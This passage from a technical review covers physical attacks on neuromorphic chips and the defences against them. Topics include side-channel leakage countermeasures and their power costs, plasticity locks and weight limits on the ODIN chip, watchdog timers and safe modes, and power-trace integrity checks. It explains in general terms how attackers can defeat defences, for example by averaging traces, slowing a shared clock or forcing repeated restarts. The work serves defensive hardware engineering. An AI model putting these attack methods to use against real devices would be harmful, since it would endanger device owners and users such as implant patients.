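The second defence, current balancing, adds a small bank of resistors to each connection. During a spike, the bank carries a current that offsets a fixed fraction of the connection's effect on the supply current. If it offsets half, connections that would raise the supply current by 2, 3 and 5 microamps raise it by 1, 1.5 and 2.5 instead. The designer has to calibrate the resistors once for each neuron.

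Leakage was measured as the share of the secret information that one part of the circuit reveals during one spike window. The results below are for the connections, which leaked the most.

| Defence | Share of information revealed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| Jitter | 0.43 |
| Balancing | 0.22 |
| Both | 0.17 |

Jitter probably helps less because the attack finds the spikes in each trace and aligns its measurements to them. Balancing reduces the signal itself, but if it halves the signal, an attacker can recover the same precision in ordinary noise by averaging about four times as many traces.

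The paper's summary reports a leakage reduction of 38 to 70 per cent for at most 9 per cent more power, but the 38 per cent is the best result for the recurrent circuits that the team used for comparison. Across the six data sets, the spiking circuits leaked 50 to 70 per cent less, used 7 to 9 per cent more power and 3.5 to 5 per cent more area, and lost at most half a percentage point of accuracy. The circuit with the largest increase in power also had the smallest reduction in leakage.

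*SCANN* proposes decoys, extra neurons that receive random spikes and connect to nothing else. They add false pulses to the power trace. When decoys make up 10 per cent of a network's neurons, power use rises by about 10 per cent and accuracy is unchanged. However, an attacker who can repeat the same input can average out the random pulses.

The paper also suggests using smaller transistors in each neuron's first inverter. Small transistors vary more from one neuron to the next, so a real chip's power draw no longer matches the attacker's templates. The variation could also reduce accuracy. This advice conflicts with the supply-shift defence that enlarges the upper transistor of the same inverter.

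*ARMOR-IMC* (2026), a study of in-memory computing, rejects fixed power balancing because this method requires knowing each input's exact power deficit and leaves a constant signature that averaging can reveal. It proposes adding a new random amount of power consumption on every run instead. Averaging can weaken this defence too. If the noise is ten times as large as the difference the attacker is looking for, averaging 10,000 repetitions reduces the noise to a tenth of that difference.

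### Costs on a battery-powered device

Defences for digital in-memory accelerators need more power and area. *Make it Darker* protects a network that has one-bit weights by randomising the order of its inputs and redesigning its counter. An ordinary binary counter changes four bits when it goes from 7 to 8 but only one when it goes from 8 to 9. The new counter uses a Gray code, in which every step changes exactly one bit, and it advances regardless of the data. The design needs 37 per cent more area and 51.2 per cent more power.

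*Securing Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* describes two alternative defences, a balanced, obfuscated path and a glitch-aware design that better resists advanced attacks. Sorrentino and colleagues report that what are evidently the same two designs use 89.8 and 356 per cent more energy, respectively. They also describe ProtFe, which can either hide writes to ferroelectric memory, using 0.2 per cent more energy, or balance the current between parts of the array, using 7.1 per cent more. ProtFe's overhead is low partly because it protects only the memory.

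| Defence | Tested on | Extra power or energy | Extra area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-current driver | Spiking, simulated | 3% of the driver | Negligible |
| Comparator with fixed threshold | Spiking, simulated | 11% | Negligible without the reference |
| Larger transistor | Spiking, simulated | 25% | Negligible |
| Bandgap reference | Spiking, simulated | No figure | 65% for 200 neurons |
| Retuned learning rates | Spiking, simulated | None | None |
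| Dummy neuron | Spiking, simulated | About 1% | About 1% |
| Error-correcting code, 64-bit words | Calculation only | No figure | 12.5% more weight memory |
| Triplicated output neurons | Spiking, simulated | No figure | 0.08–1.1% more neurons |
| Jitter and balancing | Spiking, simulated | 7–9% | 3.5–5% |
| Random decoy neurons | Spiking, simulated | About 10% | About 10% more neurons |
| ProtFe | Ferroelectric memory, simulated | 0.2% or 7.1% | Near zero or 0.6% |
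| Gray-code counter | One-bit conventional network | 51.2% | 37% |
| Balanced, obfuscated path | Digital in-memory accelerator, simulated | 89.8% | 44% |
| Glitch-aware design | Digital in-memory accelerator, simulated | 356% | 214% |
| Full masking | One-bit conventional network | No figure | 5.9 times |
| Threshold implementation | Conventional network | 5.5 times | 64% |

If the chip draws all of a device's power and the battery normally lasts 100 days, a 9 per cent increase in power shortens battery life to 92 days. The two in-memory defences shorten it to 53 and 22 days. In a real device the sensor and radio also draw power, so the effect would be smaller.

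The lower-overhead defences would therefore fit most devices. A constant-current driver, a comparator, a dummy neuron, and jitter with balancing together add about 24 per cent at most, excluding the power of the bandgap reference. Masking that takes several times the energy could remove the reason for choosing a spiking chip, though it might suit a small network whose weights are especially valuable.

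Measurements on conventional accelerators may understate how much power a defence adds to spiking hardware. A conventional accelerator is busy for most of a calculation, so a counter that advances on every clock tick adds a modest amount of power. If a spiking circuit is active on only 5 per cent of ticks, making it active on all of them multiplies its switching activity by 20. A defence that runs only when spikes arrive avoids this increase but leaves the timing of the spikes visible.

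### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence can look strong because it was tested with an attack designed for an unprotected chip. Sapui and colleagues partly avoid this by rerunning all their attacks on the protected circuit, including training the classifiers, as an attacker with a protected device to practise on could do. They do not report a new attack designed to undo the jitter or the balancing. Probst and colleagues tested masking and shuffling with their own attack, and the evaluation of the two in-memory designs included correlation power analysis, a general leakage test and clustering.

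Attacks designed against a particular defence have succeeded. Sorrentino and colleagues describe CiMSAT, which targets in-memory accelerators that hide their weights behind a fixed secret key. It broke 90 per cent of 176 protected configurations within 1,000 seconds, and 98 per cent within about a day. *Double Strike* (2026) breaks defences that use approximate calculation to protect conventional networks.

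The defences against faults have had easier tests. Nagarajan and colleagues tested their improved circuits with the same kinds of supply shift they had applied to the originals, and Spyrou and colleagues studied hardware faults that no attacker had chosen. An informed attacker would try supply voltages outside the bandgap reference's rated range, faults much shorter than the dummy neuron's sampling period, and laser spots that miss the dummy neuron.

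## Plasticity locks and weight limits under physical attack

A plasticity lock is any hardware mechanism that stops weights from changing after deployment. A weight limit is a maximum or minimum that the hardware enforces on stored weights. Both are useful even without an attacker, because the lock keeps the network as its makers tested it and the limit prevents any single connection from growing strong enough to control a neuron. How well they withstand an attacker with access to the power supply line or the silicon depends on where they are stored on the chip and what else affects the chip's behaviour.

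### Ways to stop a chip from learning

ODIN, the 256-neuron research chip, is a good example because its designers have published its source code and documentation. Frenkel, Lefebvre and colleagues (2018), in the paper that introduced the chip, give each connection four bits. Three hold the weight, from 0 to 7, and the fourth switches learning on or off for that connection. The learning rule is spike-driven synaptic plasticity, a relative of STDP that doesn't compare spike times. Each time a spike arrives, the chip can change the weight by one step:

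$$w \to w + 1 \text{ if } V \geq \theta_m \text{ and } \theta_1 \leq Ca < \theta_3$$

$$w \to w - 1 \text{ if } V < \theta_m \text{ and } \theta_1 \leq Ca < \theta_2$$

Here $V$ is the receiving neuron's membrane potential and $Ca$ is a 3-bit measure of how much that neuron has fired recently. The four thresholds in the rule control only learning and are separate from the neuron's firing threshold.

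The chip's 2019 documentation from UCLouvain, the Belgian university that designed it, describes further controls. One bit per neuron enables learning in all 256 of that neuron's incoming connections. A single bit in a global register makes every connection learn, whatever its own bit says. A lock that uses only the 65,536 connection bits therefore depends on that one register bit. The connection bits take up 8 kilobytes, a quarter of the chip's weight memory, while the neuron bits take up 32 bytes. The documentation lists no override for the neuron bits.

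The neuron bits may still not stop every weight change. ODIN has an optional mechanism, bistability, that moves weights in the upper half of the range towards the top and those in the lower half towards the bottom. A command on the input bus triggers it. According to the documentation, bistability is the only part of learning that does not rely on the neuron, so it might still work when the neurons are locked. Repeated commands would then turn a weight of 5 into 7 and a weight of 2 into 0.

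ODIN's configuration registers have no default value, so the device has to write them every time it powers up. It can't read them back, so it can't confirm directly that the lock is on. It could instead pause the network and compare the weights with a saved copy, or use a monitoring mode that reports changes to one chosen connection. The bus that sets the registers can also read and write the weights. This is convenient on a research chip, but a product would have to restrict the bus as well as the learning circuit.

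Designers can stop learning in other ways, each of which depends on something different.

| Way to stop learning | What it depends on | What remains on the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration bit | A stored bit, usually in a register or SRAM | The learning circuit and the path for writing weights |
| Zero learning rate | A stored number, or a bias voltage in an analog circuit | The same, and the learning circuit may keep running |
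| One-time fuse | A permanent physical change and the circuit that reads it | The learning circuit, switched off |
| Disabled write supply | A switch or regulator that stays off | A learning circuit that can calculate changes but not store them |
| No learning circuit | The layout of the chip | The path for loading weights |

ODIN has no learning rate to set to zero, because every weight update is one step. Setting $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$ to the same value would also stop learning, since no value of $Ca$ could then satisfy either condition for an update. That lock would depend on nine stored bits per neuron. In an analog circuit, a learning rate of zero may be set by a bias voltage that keeps a transistor off. Transistors leak slightly even when off, so the weights could still change slowly.

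Conventional chips often read their fuses at start-up and copy the result into a latch, which then controls the rest of the circuit. In such a design, the fuse is permanent, but while the chip is running the lock depends on an ordinary stored bit that may change.

Disabling the write supply suits memristors and other non-volatile memories, which need a higher voltage for writing than for reading. SRAM normally uses the same supply for both. Cutting the write supply can't stop a memristor's conductance from drifting over time, which Sorrentino and colleagues list among the device properties that matter for security. ODIN's documentation lists neither a fuse nor a separate write supply.

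Leaving out the learning circuit is the most robust choice, because no stored setting can then turn learning on. A cut-down version of ODIN does this and keeps the same number of neurons and connections. However, the chip loses the ability to adapt to new conditions by itself, which is why Frenkel and colleagues included learning.

None of the hardware studies that Sorrentino and colleagues tabulate tests a plasticity lock, on a neuromorphic chip or in simulation. Such a test may exist elsewhere, but for now the case for any lock rests on its design and on experience with conventional chips. Breier and Hou cite low-cost electromagnetic attacks that overcame a secure boot and the firmware protection of an internet-connected device. A lock that is a stored setting should therefore not count as secure just because software can't change it.

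### What a lock protects

While a chip is learning, a temporary fault can cause permanent damage. Suppose an ODIN connection has a weight of 7, and a fault keeps the receiving neuron's potential below $\theta_m$ whenever a spike arrives. If the neuron's recent activity is in the range for learning, each spike lowers the weight by one. After seven spikes the weight is zero, and it stays there when the fault ends. With learning locked, the same fault may prevent some of the neuron's output spikes, but the weight stays at 7.

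The closest simulated evidence for such lasting damage is the timed attack in *Fault Injection Attacks in Spiking Neural Networks and Countermeasures*, which shifted thresholds during part of the training, though its figures are doubtful. The paper lists the weights and the learning rate as assets but did not study them, so it can't show how a network would respond to a fault in the learning circuit.

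Nazari, Gubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Securing On-Chip Learning*, review the security risks of chips that learn, with a focus on spiking networks. According to Sorrentino and colleagues, they cover four kinds of attack, and a lock would affect each of them differently:

- In data poisoning, the attacker supplies misleading examples for the network to learn from. A working lock stops this completely.
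- In evasion, the attacker designs an input that the finished network misclassifies. A lock has no effect, and it gives the attacker a network that stays the same between attempts.
- Fault injection can alter thresholds or connection strengths and so change what the network learns. A lock prevents the learning but not the fault.
- Power measurements during training can reveal spikes and the behaviour of connections. A lock removes the power used for weight updates, but ordinary spikes still draw current.

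As an overview, the review is better evidence of what could go wrong than of how likely each attack is. The protections it proposes are mostly for chips that keep learning. They include mapping the network around known faults, adding noise to the input encoding to disguise the power signal, duplicating driver circuits, and checking inputs before the network learns from them.

A lock also makes permanent any damage done to the weights before it is set, whether by poisoning the training data or by disturbing the chip during training. The maker could guard against this by testing the network after training and comparing the weights in each unit with an approved copy before setting the lock.

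A network's behaviour depends on more than its weights. In the simulated analog neurons, a 20 per cent drop in supply voltage lowers the threshold by about 18 per cent, and a plasticity lock does not prevent this. The network may then respond differently to the same input even though a check of every stored weight finds no error.

*Efficient Implementation of a Multi-Layer Gradient-Free Online-Trainable Spiking Neural Network on FPGA* describes hardware that trains both a network's weights and its thresholds while it runs. Locking only the weights would leave the thresholds trainable, so an attacker could still cause lasting changes through them.

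### Weight limits and effective weight

How strongly a spike affects a neuron depends on the size of its weight relative to the threshold. Dividing the equation for the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron by the threshold $\theta$ gives

$$\frac{v_t}{\theta} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\theta}\, s_{i,t} + \beta\, \frac{v_{t-1}}{\theta} - z_{t-1}$$

and the neuron fires when $v_t/\theta$ reaches 1. The weights and the threshold now appear only as the ratio $w_i/\theta$, the effective weight. If the threshold falls by a fraction $x$, every effective weight is multiplied by

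$$\frac{1}{1 - x}$$

An 18 per cent drop in the threshold has the same effect as making every weight about 22 per cent larger, since 1/0.82 is about 1.22, but every stored weight remains within its limit.

Suppose a designer wants to prevent two simultaneous spikes from making a resting neuron fire. With a threshold of 1.0, a weight limit of 0.45 is enough, because two spikes add up to at most 0.9. If the threshold drops to 0.82, two spikes of the maximum weight make the neuron fire, just as two spikes of weight about 0.55 would at the original threshold.

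Repeated weak input can cross the threshold in the same way. If a neuron keeps 90 per cent of its potential from one step to the next and receives a spike of weight 0.09 at every step, its potential levels off just below 0.9. It never fires with a threshold of 1.0, but lowering the threshold to 0.82 makes it fire about once every 23 steps.

In analog circuits, the supply voltage can also change the input current that a spike produces, which further alters the effective weight. The table combines the simulated currents and thresholds of the axon hillock neuron to show what the effective weight would be in each case for a stored weight of 0.45, ignoring the membrane's leak.

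| Change in supply | Input current | Threshold | A weight of 0.45 acts like | Can two spikes make the neuron fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.45 | No |
| Neurons' supply 20% lower | 100% | 82% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Drivers' supply 20% higher | 132% | 100% | 0.59 | Yes |
| Neurons' supply lower and drivers' supply higher | 132% | 82% | 0.72 | Yes |
| Shared supply 20% lower | 68% | 82% | 0.37 | No |
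| Shared supply 20% higher | 132% | 117% | 0.51 | Yes, only just |

Lowering the shared supply voltage effectively tightens the weight limit, and raising it loosens the limit. These figures also apply only to a neuron that starts from zero. In steady firing, where the membrane voltage rises by an amount proportional to the supply voltage, lowering the neurons' supply by 20 per cent makes the weights act as if they were 25 per cent larger.

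A classifier may tolerate such a uniform change, but a rule about how many spikes it takes to fire a neuron is more fragile because it depends on the actual values.

The designer can allow for the shift by choosing a lower limit. To prevent $k$ simultaneous spikes from firing a resting neuron when the threshold may fall by a fraction $x$, the limit $W$ must satisfy

$$k\,W < (1 - x)\,\theta$$

For two spikes and an 18 per cent drop, $W$ has to be below 0.41 instead of 0.5. If the drivers' supply can also rise, the limit falls to about 0.31. A lower limit narrows the range of weights, which could reduce accuracy if the network relies on a few strong connections.

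Another possibility is to keep the ratio of input current to threshold steady, rather than fixing each separately. If the input current were proportional to the supply voltage, a 20 per cent drop in voltage would reduce the current by 20 per cent and the threshold by 18 per cent, so the effective weights would change by only about 2 per cent. This would work only if the supply shifted equally for the current drivers and the neurons, so it would not help against a laser aimed at one of them. The 2 per cent estimate is calculated from simulated figures, and the design would still need testing.

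### Limits in digital chips

A digital chip may enforce its weight limit only when it writes a weight. On ODIN, the learning circuit checks for overflow before it stores the new value. Without this check, strengthening a weight of 7 would give 8, which doesn't fit in three bits, so the stored weight would wrap round to 0. Weakening a weight of 0 would wrap it round to 7. Frenkel and colleagues' block diagram and timing description show no range check when a spike later arrives and the chip reads the weight and passes it to the neuron.

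ODIN hardly needs a range check on its weights, because three-bit weights can't exceed 7. A bit flip can still turn a weight of 3 into 7, but a range check would accept the result because it is within the limit.

The check matters more when the weight limit is tighter than the range the storage format can hold. The example neuron has a threshold of 1.0, and its input A has a weight of 0.4, which the chip stores as 40 in an 8-bit number. If the designer limits weights to between −50 and 50, the learning circuit will never store 104, but a bit flip can still change 40 to 104. One remedy is to replace any out-of-range value with the nearest allowed one as the chip reads it. The table shows the effect of this remedy for the four bits whose flips affect when the neuron fires.

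| Flipped bit | Stored value | No check at reading | Out-of-range value replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | Fires at step three | Fires at step three |
| 4 | 56 | Fires at step two | Fires at step three |
| 5 | 8 | Never fires | Never fires |
| 6 | 104 | Fires at steps one and three | Fires at step three |
| 7 | −88 | Never fires | Never fires |

Replacing the value restores the correct timing in two of the four cases. If the chip instead treated an out-of-range weight as an error and reloaded the original, it would also correct the −88, but it would still miss the 8, which is a legal weight. An error-correcting code would catch all four, so a range check is weaker protection, though it needs less hardware.

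Checking weights for corruption at every read takes energy. On ODIN, one input spike normally reaches all 256 neurons and would require 256 checks. The chip could instead scan its 8,192 words of weight memory from time to time, but the network would use any corrupted weight until the next scan.

The effective weight can change on a digital chip too, although a modest supply shift won't change it. ODIN stores each neuron's 8-bit firing threshold in a separate memory from the weights. With a threshold of 100 and no leak, a neuron starting from zero needs 15 spikes of the maximum weight to fire. If a bit flip lowers the threshold by 64, to 36, the neuron needs only six. The stored weights remain correct, so a checksum that covers only the weight memory would not detect the fault.

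ODIN also stores the signs of its weights separately, in a register that holds one bit per neuron. That bit makes all of the neuron's outgoing connections either excitatory or inhibitory. A single wrong bit would reverse the effect of 256 connections without changing a stored weight. Limits on weight size can't prevent this, so any check on the weights should also cover the signs and thresholds.

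One type of input event can also stimulate an ODIN neuron without using a stored weight. The event carries its own 3-bit weight and sign, which the chip applies directly. A designer who wanted a weight limit below 7 would have to enforce it on these events as well as in the learning circuit.

### Fixed weights and side-channel attacks

Locking the weights may make them easier to steal. Correlation power analysis combines many traces on the assumption that the secret stays the same throughout. Probst and colleagues needed about 2,000 local electromagnetic traces to recover two weights from their FPGA network, whose weights did not change. If a chip kept learning during the measurements, some of the traces would correspond to different weight values. That locking helps the attacker is an inference, since their experiment did not include a learning network.

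If a weight has its original value in only a fraction $f$ of the traces, and the other traces contribute only noise, the correlation for the correct guess falls to about $f$ times its normal value. The attacker then needs roughly $1/f^2$ times as many traces. If $f$ is one quarter, the attacker needs 32,000 traces instead of 2,000. The real increase would probably be smaller, because a weight that has changed by one step often produces a similar pattern of bit changes and still contributes to the correlation.

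Several things could reduce the benefit further. A device that keeps its working weights in SRAM loses them when it powers down, so unless it saves what it has learned, it restarts from the same weights each time. An attacker who knows the learning rule could also include the weight changes in the predictions. This would be laborious on ODIN, because each change depends on the receiving neuron's potential and recent activity, which depend on its other weights. Probst and colleagues' later attack uses many points within a single trace, so it should need the weights to stay constant for less time.

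Learning could even give the attacker more to measure, because each update writes to memory and draws current that depends on whether the weight changed. This fits Nazari and colleagues' concern about power measurements during training, but their paper is a review, so it can't show how much information such a signal would carry.

Learning has a clearer advantage over locking the weights when a maker sells many units of the same product. Devices that learn from their owners gradually diverge, so weights extracted from one unit describe the others less accurately than if all were locked. The extracted weights may still be valuable, because each unit probably retains much of what the maker trained into it.

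Leaving a chip's weights unlocked is therefore a doubtful way to protect them. Its effect on an attacker with measuring equipment is untested, and it lets poisoned data and temporary faults cause lasting changes. A maker worried about theft would do better to lock the weights and use masking or shuffling, because researchers have at least measured how those methods affect such attacks.

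## Watchdog circuits and safe modes under physical attack

A watchdog is a circuit that resets a chip or forces it into a safe mode when an expected signal fails to arrive or a measured value leaves its range. Unlike a plasticity lock, which is meant to prevent weight changes, a watchdog only limits how long a fault lasts, and only if the fault triggers it without also disabling it.

### Timers

The simplest watchdog is a timer that the device's software has to restart before it runs out. If the software hangs, the timer expires and resets the chip. Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits* describes this design and three stricter ones, and gives their grades for diagnostic coverage under IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* defines diagnostic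 coverage as the share of a component's failure rate that a safety mechanism detects or controls.

| Watchdog | What the chip must do | What it can miss | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple timer | Refresh before a deadline | Work that finishes too early or in the wrong order | Low |
| Window timer | Refresh neither too late nor too early | Work done in the wrong order | Medium |
| Window timer with sequence check | Complete every step in order, then refresh on time | Wrong results from the right steps | High |
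| Challenge and response | Calculate the reply to a changing number | Faults that leave this calculation intact | Not listed |

Suppose a program normally takes 8 milliseconds to do its work and refresh the watchdog timer, but a fault makes it skip half the work and refresh the timer after 4. A simple watchdog with a 10-millisecond deadline accepts the early refresh and restarts its count as usual. A window watchdog that accepts refreshes only between 7 and 10 milliseconds resets the chip.

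Analog Devices describes a challenge-and-response chip that steps through 255 numbers in a fixed order, using a published formula. Correct replies can show that a processor still calculates correctly, but an attacker who knows the formula can calculate them too.

Watchdog timers are harder to use with spiking chips. An ordinary processor beside the spiking chip may send the refreshes, and it can keep sending them after the spiking chip has stopped. A healthy spiking chip may also produce no output when its sensor detects nothing, so the designer has to send it regular test spikes to distinguish it from a failed one. These test spikes use some of the energy that idling saves.

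A watchdog timer does not detect a network that runs on schedule but gives wrong results. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) recorded this kind of failure in a conventional image classifier under a proton beam. Seven faults stopped the program, and two others left it running but returning wrong classes. During the longer of these two, it assigned 39 consecutive images to the same class, although none of the ten test images belonged to it. Results still arrived every 23 to 24 milliseconds, and the monitors that checked whether the system was running reported nothing.

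A rule that flags long runs of identical outputs could have detected that fault within a second, but it would also raise a false alarm when a working camera faced an unchanging scene.

### Monitors of voltage, temperature and spikes

A voltage monitor compares the supply with fixed limits. Limits set 5 per cent above and below normal would catch the 20 per cent shift in the simulated attacks on analog neurons, but an attacker could still move the supply by 4 per cent undetected. A very short glitch may also end before the monitor responds. Breier and Hou describe faster sensors that detect sudden changes in the electromagnetic field, and say similar sensors work against lasers. They add that an attacker with more precise equipment can stay outside a sensor's range.

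Temperature limits help against attacks that depend on heat. In the *NeuroHammer* simulation, for example, memristors flipped after fewer writes in warm surroundings. However, a single sensor would probably miss one memory cell heating up.

Counting spikes gives more information about the network itself and can reveal a neuron that fires constantly, which was often the most damaging fault in the simulations. Raptis and colleagues describe a proposal to count spikes in each group of neurons and train a classifier to recognise abnormal counts. They note that spiking accelerators usually lack the hardware to record internal spikes, and that a Trojan could falsify a neuron's output before it reached the counter.

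Software can do the counting on some chips. *Dynamic Reliability Management in Neuromorphic Computing* (2021) uses a 16-bit counter for each neuron in 12 tiles of 128 neurons, which takes 3 kilobytes in total.

Deciding which spike counts are normal is harder. *NeuroXplorer 1.0* (2021) reports that the firing rates of 100 neurons in an image classifier depend on the image. In *Neuromorphic Parameter Estimation for Power Converter Health Monitoring Using Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), the spike rate of a network monitoring a power converter jumps from 6.3 to 11.8 per cent when the converter develops a fault. A watchdog that reset the network at 10 per cent would stop it from reporting that fault. With a limit of 12 per cent, a fault in the chip could nearly double the normal rate without setting off an alarm.

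A dummy neuron avoids this problem because its input never changes, but it shows only the condition of its own circuit. Total counts also miss a fault that makes one output neuron fire in place of another.

### False alarms and missed faults

Suppose a healthy network averages 1,000 spikes per second, with a standard deviation of 50, and a watchdog checks the count every second. A fault raises the average to 1,200. If the counts are independent and normally distributed, the results are as follows.

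| Alarm rule | False alarms | Chance of catching a 1-second fault | Chance of catching a 10-second fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One count outside 850–1,150 | 233 a day | 84% | Almost 100% |
| One count outside 800–1,200 | 5 a day | 50% | 99.9% |
| One count outside 750–1,250 | 1 in 20 days | 16% | 82% |
| Two counts in a row outside 850–1,150 | 0.6 a day | Under 1% | 99.9% |

Widening the limits reduces false alarms but misses more faults. Requiring two abnormal counts in a row works well against lasting faults but almost never catches a brief one. *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* (In Compliance Magazine) describes a similar feature in commercial window timers, an error accumulator that sets how many timing errors cause a reset, so the device can recover from minor errors without one. An attacker who knows the setting could space out the faults to stay below it.

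Even the strictest rule in the table produces one false alarm every 20 days, or about 18 a year. If the device suffers one attack in ten years, its owner sees more than 180 false alarms for each real one and may well start to ignore the alarms. *Towards Malware Detection via CPU Power Consumption* (2018) cites a paper by Axelsson on this problem, which researchers call the base-rate fallacy.

### Faults that disable the watchdog too

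A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables two parts that were supposed to fail independently. Texas Instruments warns in its guidance for one microcontroller family that a power failure can affect both a function and the mechanism that protects it. Shared clocks and voltage references create the same risk.

A voltage monitor can miss a drop in the supply if its reference comes from that same supply. For example, a monitor that should raise an alarm when a 1-volt supply falls below 0.9 volts can compare half the supply voltage with a fixed reference of 0.45 volts. If the supply drops to 0.8 volts, half of it is 0.40 volts, which is below the reference, so the monitor raises the alarm. But if a resistor divider sets the reference at 45 per cent of the supply, the reference also drops, to 0.36 volts, and the monitor raises no alarm. The resistor divider in the voltage-amplifier neuron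 has the same weakness.

A watchdog can miss an attack on the clock if it shares that clock with the program it monitors. Suppose the program refreshes the watchdog every 8,000 ticks and the deadline is 10,000 ticks. If an attacker halves the clock's speed, the time between refreshes doubles, but so does the deadline, and the watchdog never expires.

Many microcontrollers protect the watchdog only against failure of the main clock. The watchdog described in STMicroelectronics' *STM32G4 WDG TIMERS Independent Watchdog IWDG* has its own 32-kilohertz oscillator, so it keeps running if the main clock fails, and only a reset can disable it once it starts. According to STMicroelectronics' *HAL IWDG Overview*, this type of watchdog runs from the chip's VDD supply. A disturbance on that line could therefore affect it.

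Texas Instruments (2024) strongly recommends adding an external watchdog, whose clock, reset and power are separate from those of the chip it monitors. A short calculation supports the advice. Suppose 5 per cent of faults disable both the network and its watchdog, and the watchdog misses 1 per cent of the rest. The share of faults that go undetected is

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.01 \approx 0.06$$

Making the watchdog ten times as sensitive lowers this only to 5.1 per cent. If the supplies are separated so that only 1 per cent of faults disable both, it falls to 2 per cent.

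The calculation applies to accidental faults. An attacker who finds a fault that disables both parts can use it every time, so the relevant share is close to 100 per cent. Security engineers therefore have to assume that someone will look for a shared weakness, even one rare enough for safety engineers to accept. Separating the parts makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Breier and Hou report that attackers defeated a duplicated circuit by using two lasers to inject the same fault into both copies.

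An external watchdog sends its signals along wires on the circuit board, so someone who has opened the device could cut the reset wire. The designer can reduce this risk by having the watchdog send a continuous "permission to run" signal, so that cutting the wire stops the machine.

In a small device, the extra chip, oscillator and regulator take up space and draw current. If a sensor uses 10 microamps on average and the watchdog adds 1, battery life falls by about 9 per cent. A patch or implant may have room for only one battery. Separate regulators then protect against a disturbance on one supply line but not against a flat battery, so the device also has to be safe with no power.

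### Triggering the safe mode on purpose

A sensitive watchdog gives an attacker an easy way to disable a device. Making a network output a particular wrong answer takes a precise fault, but almost any disturbance can trip a voltage monitor. If each trip causes a two-second restart, one glitch every two seconds keeps the device out of service.

Someone holding the device could also break it, but triggering the safe mode is more useful to an attacker who has only brief access or wants the failure to look accidental. For example, someone required to wear an electronic tag might want it to stop working without visible damage.

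Whether stopping is safe depends on the machine.

| Device | If the network stops | A better safe mode |
|---|---|---|
| Wearable sensor | The wearer loses monitoring, perhaps without noticing | Sound an alarm and record the gap |
| Drone | It may fall or drift into something | Land under a simple separate controller |
| Medical implant | The patient may lose treatment | Continue a basic fixed treatment |

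If a fitness band stops working, it is a nuisance. If a fall detector stops silently, its wearer may rely on help that will not come. A drone's fallback controller needs its own sensors and a suitable place to land, and an attacker who can force a landing may be able to steal the drone. For medical implants, the right safe mode depends on the treatment. A pacemaker that loses its adaptive control can pace at a fixed rate, which keeps the patient alive but suits the heart less well, whereas an implant that stimulates the brain to prevent seizures might be better switched off.

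The fallback should be simple, with its own power supply and clock where possible. If it runs on the same spiking chip, the fault that triggered the safe mode may disable it too.

A restart clears a flipped bit in SRAM only if the device reloads its weights correctly. In the proton experiment, two faults produced wrong answers, and the program failed to restart after each of them. A restart can also briefly remove protection. For example, after every loss of power, a device built around ODIN has to restore the setting that disables learning, and it should do so before it accepts any spikes.

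Limiting the number of restarts prevents an endless loop, but it also lets an attacker shut the device down by forcing restarts until it reaches the limit. At that point, a drone might stay grounded until someone inspects it, while an implant should stay in its basic treatment mode and alert the patient.

### Checking a network by its power trace

A device's owner can also use the side-channel leakage that attackers exploit. If the device draws current in a known pattern when it runs the right network, a different pattern suggests that something has changed.

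Power monitoring was used to detect attacks before it was applied to neural networks. *MAD-EN* (2022) describes early methods that raised an alarm when an 8-bit microcontroller's power stayed above a limit for a set time. *Malware Detection on General-Purpose Computers Using Power Consumption Monitoring* (2017) reviews work on phones, embedded systems and radios, some of which compared power signatures with expected behaviour. Slow measurements miss much of a processor's activity. *Towards Malware Detection via CPU Power Consumption* sampled power about 100 times a second, and a 1-gigahertz processor would run some 10 million cycles between samples at that rate.

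*Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) used faster measurements to check whether someone had altered a neural network on a microcontroller. Before deployment, the owner runs the network 500 times on the same input, each time recording the voltage across a small resistor in the supply line. A filter keeps the frequency at which the calculation shows most clearly. One recording becomes the template, and the owner scores how closely each of the other 499 matches it. Later, the device runs the same input five times, and a statistical test compares the five new match scores with the 499 old ones.

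Five runs can be enough because the test uses ranks. If nothing has changed, the chance that all five new scores fall below all 499 old ones is about 1 in 266 billion. This assumes the new scores vary independently. A change in temperature could lower all five together, so the real risk of a false alarm is higher.

The researchers altered four networks in three ways, including a bit-flip attack that changed only four values in the last layer. They made the changes in software and measured power on the real chip. The method detected every altered network and raised no false alarms. But only 400 of the 1,600 tests used unaltered networks, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.75 per cent. At that rate, hourly checks would raise a false alarm about every six days.

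*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) uses a similar method to detect misleading inputs. After each classification, the device compares the power trace with a template for the predicted class. In 318,400 tests on two microcontrollers, the method missed 40 misleading inputs and raised no false alarms. Classification and checking took about 2.6 milliseconds on the chip, compared with 0.96 for classification alone. Sending the trace to another chip for analysis took between 13 and 871 milliseconds, depending on the connection. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel almost 9 metres in 871 milliseconds.

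The statistics need an independent check. The formula in the paper tests whether the average of the reference scores differs from the new score, and an average of 100 scores varies much less than a single score. Applied literally, the formula would flag nearly two-thirds of harmless inputs, but the paper reports no false alarms. The experiments may have used the formula differently. The paper also assumes that the attacker has no physical access, but someone who opened the device could disconnect the measuring resistor or replay an old trace.

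Both studies used conventional networks on ordinary microcontrollers, where one processor does most of the computation. A spiking chip's current follows its activity closely, which should help detection. But on a chip with many neurons working in parallel, one changed weight might have too little effect on the total current to detect, for the same reason that whole-chip power failed to reveal weights in the 100-neuron FPGA attack. The *Michscan* template is also valid for only one device and one version of the network. The owner of a chip that keeps learning would have to replace the template constantly, so this check suits fixed weights best.

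Defences that hide activity would probably weaken the owner's template matching. If current balancing halves the signal, the owner needs about 20 traces instead of 5 for the same precision. Spike-time jitter makes a trace match its template less well, and random decoys add noise. Matching could still work alongside these defences, since jitter and balancing reduced the leakage in the simulated flexible circuits without removing it. It is also easier for an owner to collect 20 traces than for an attacker to collect the thousands needed to extract weights.

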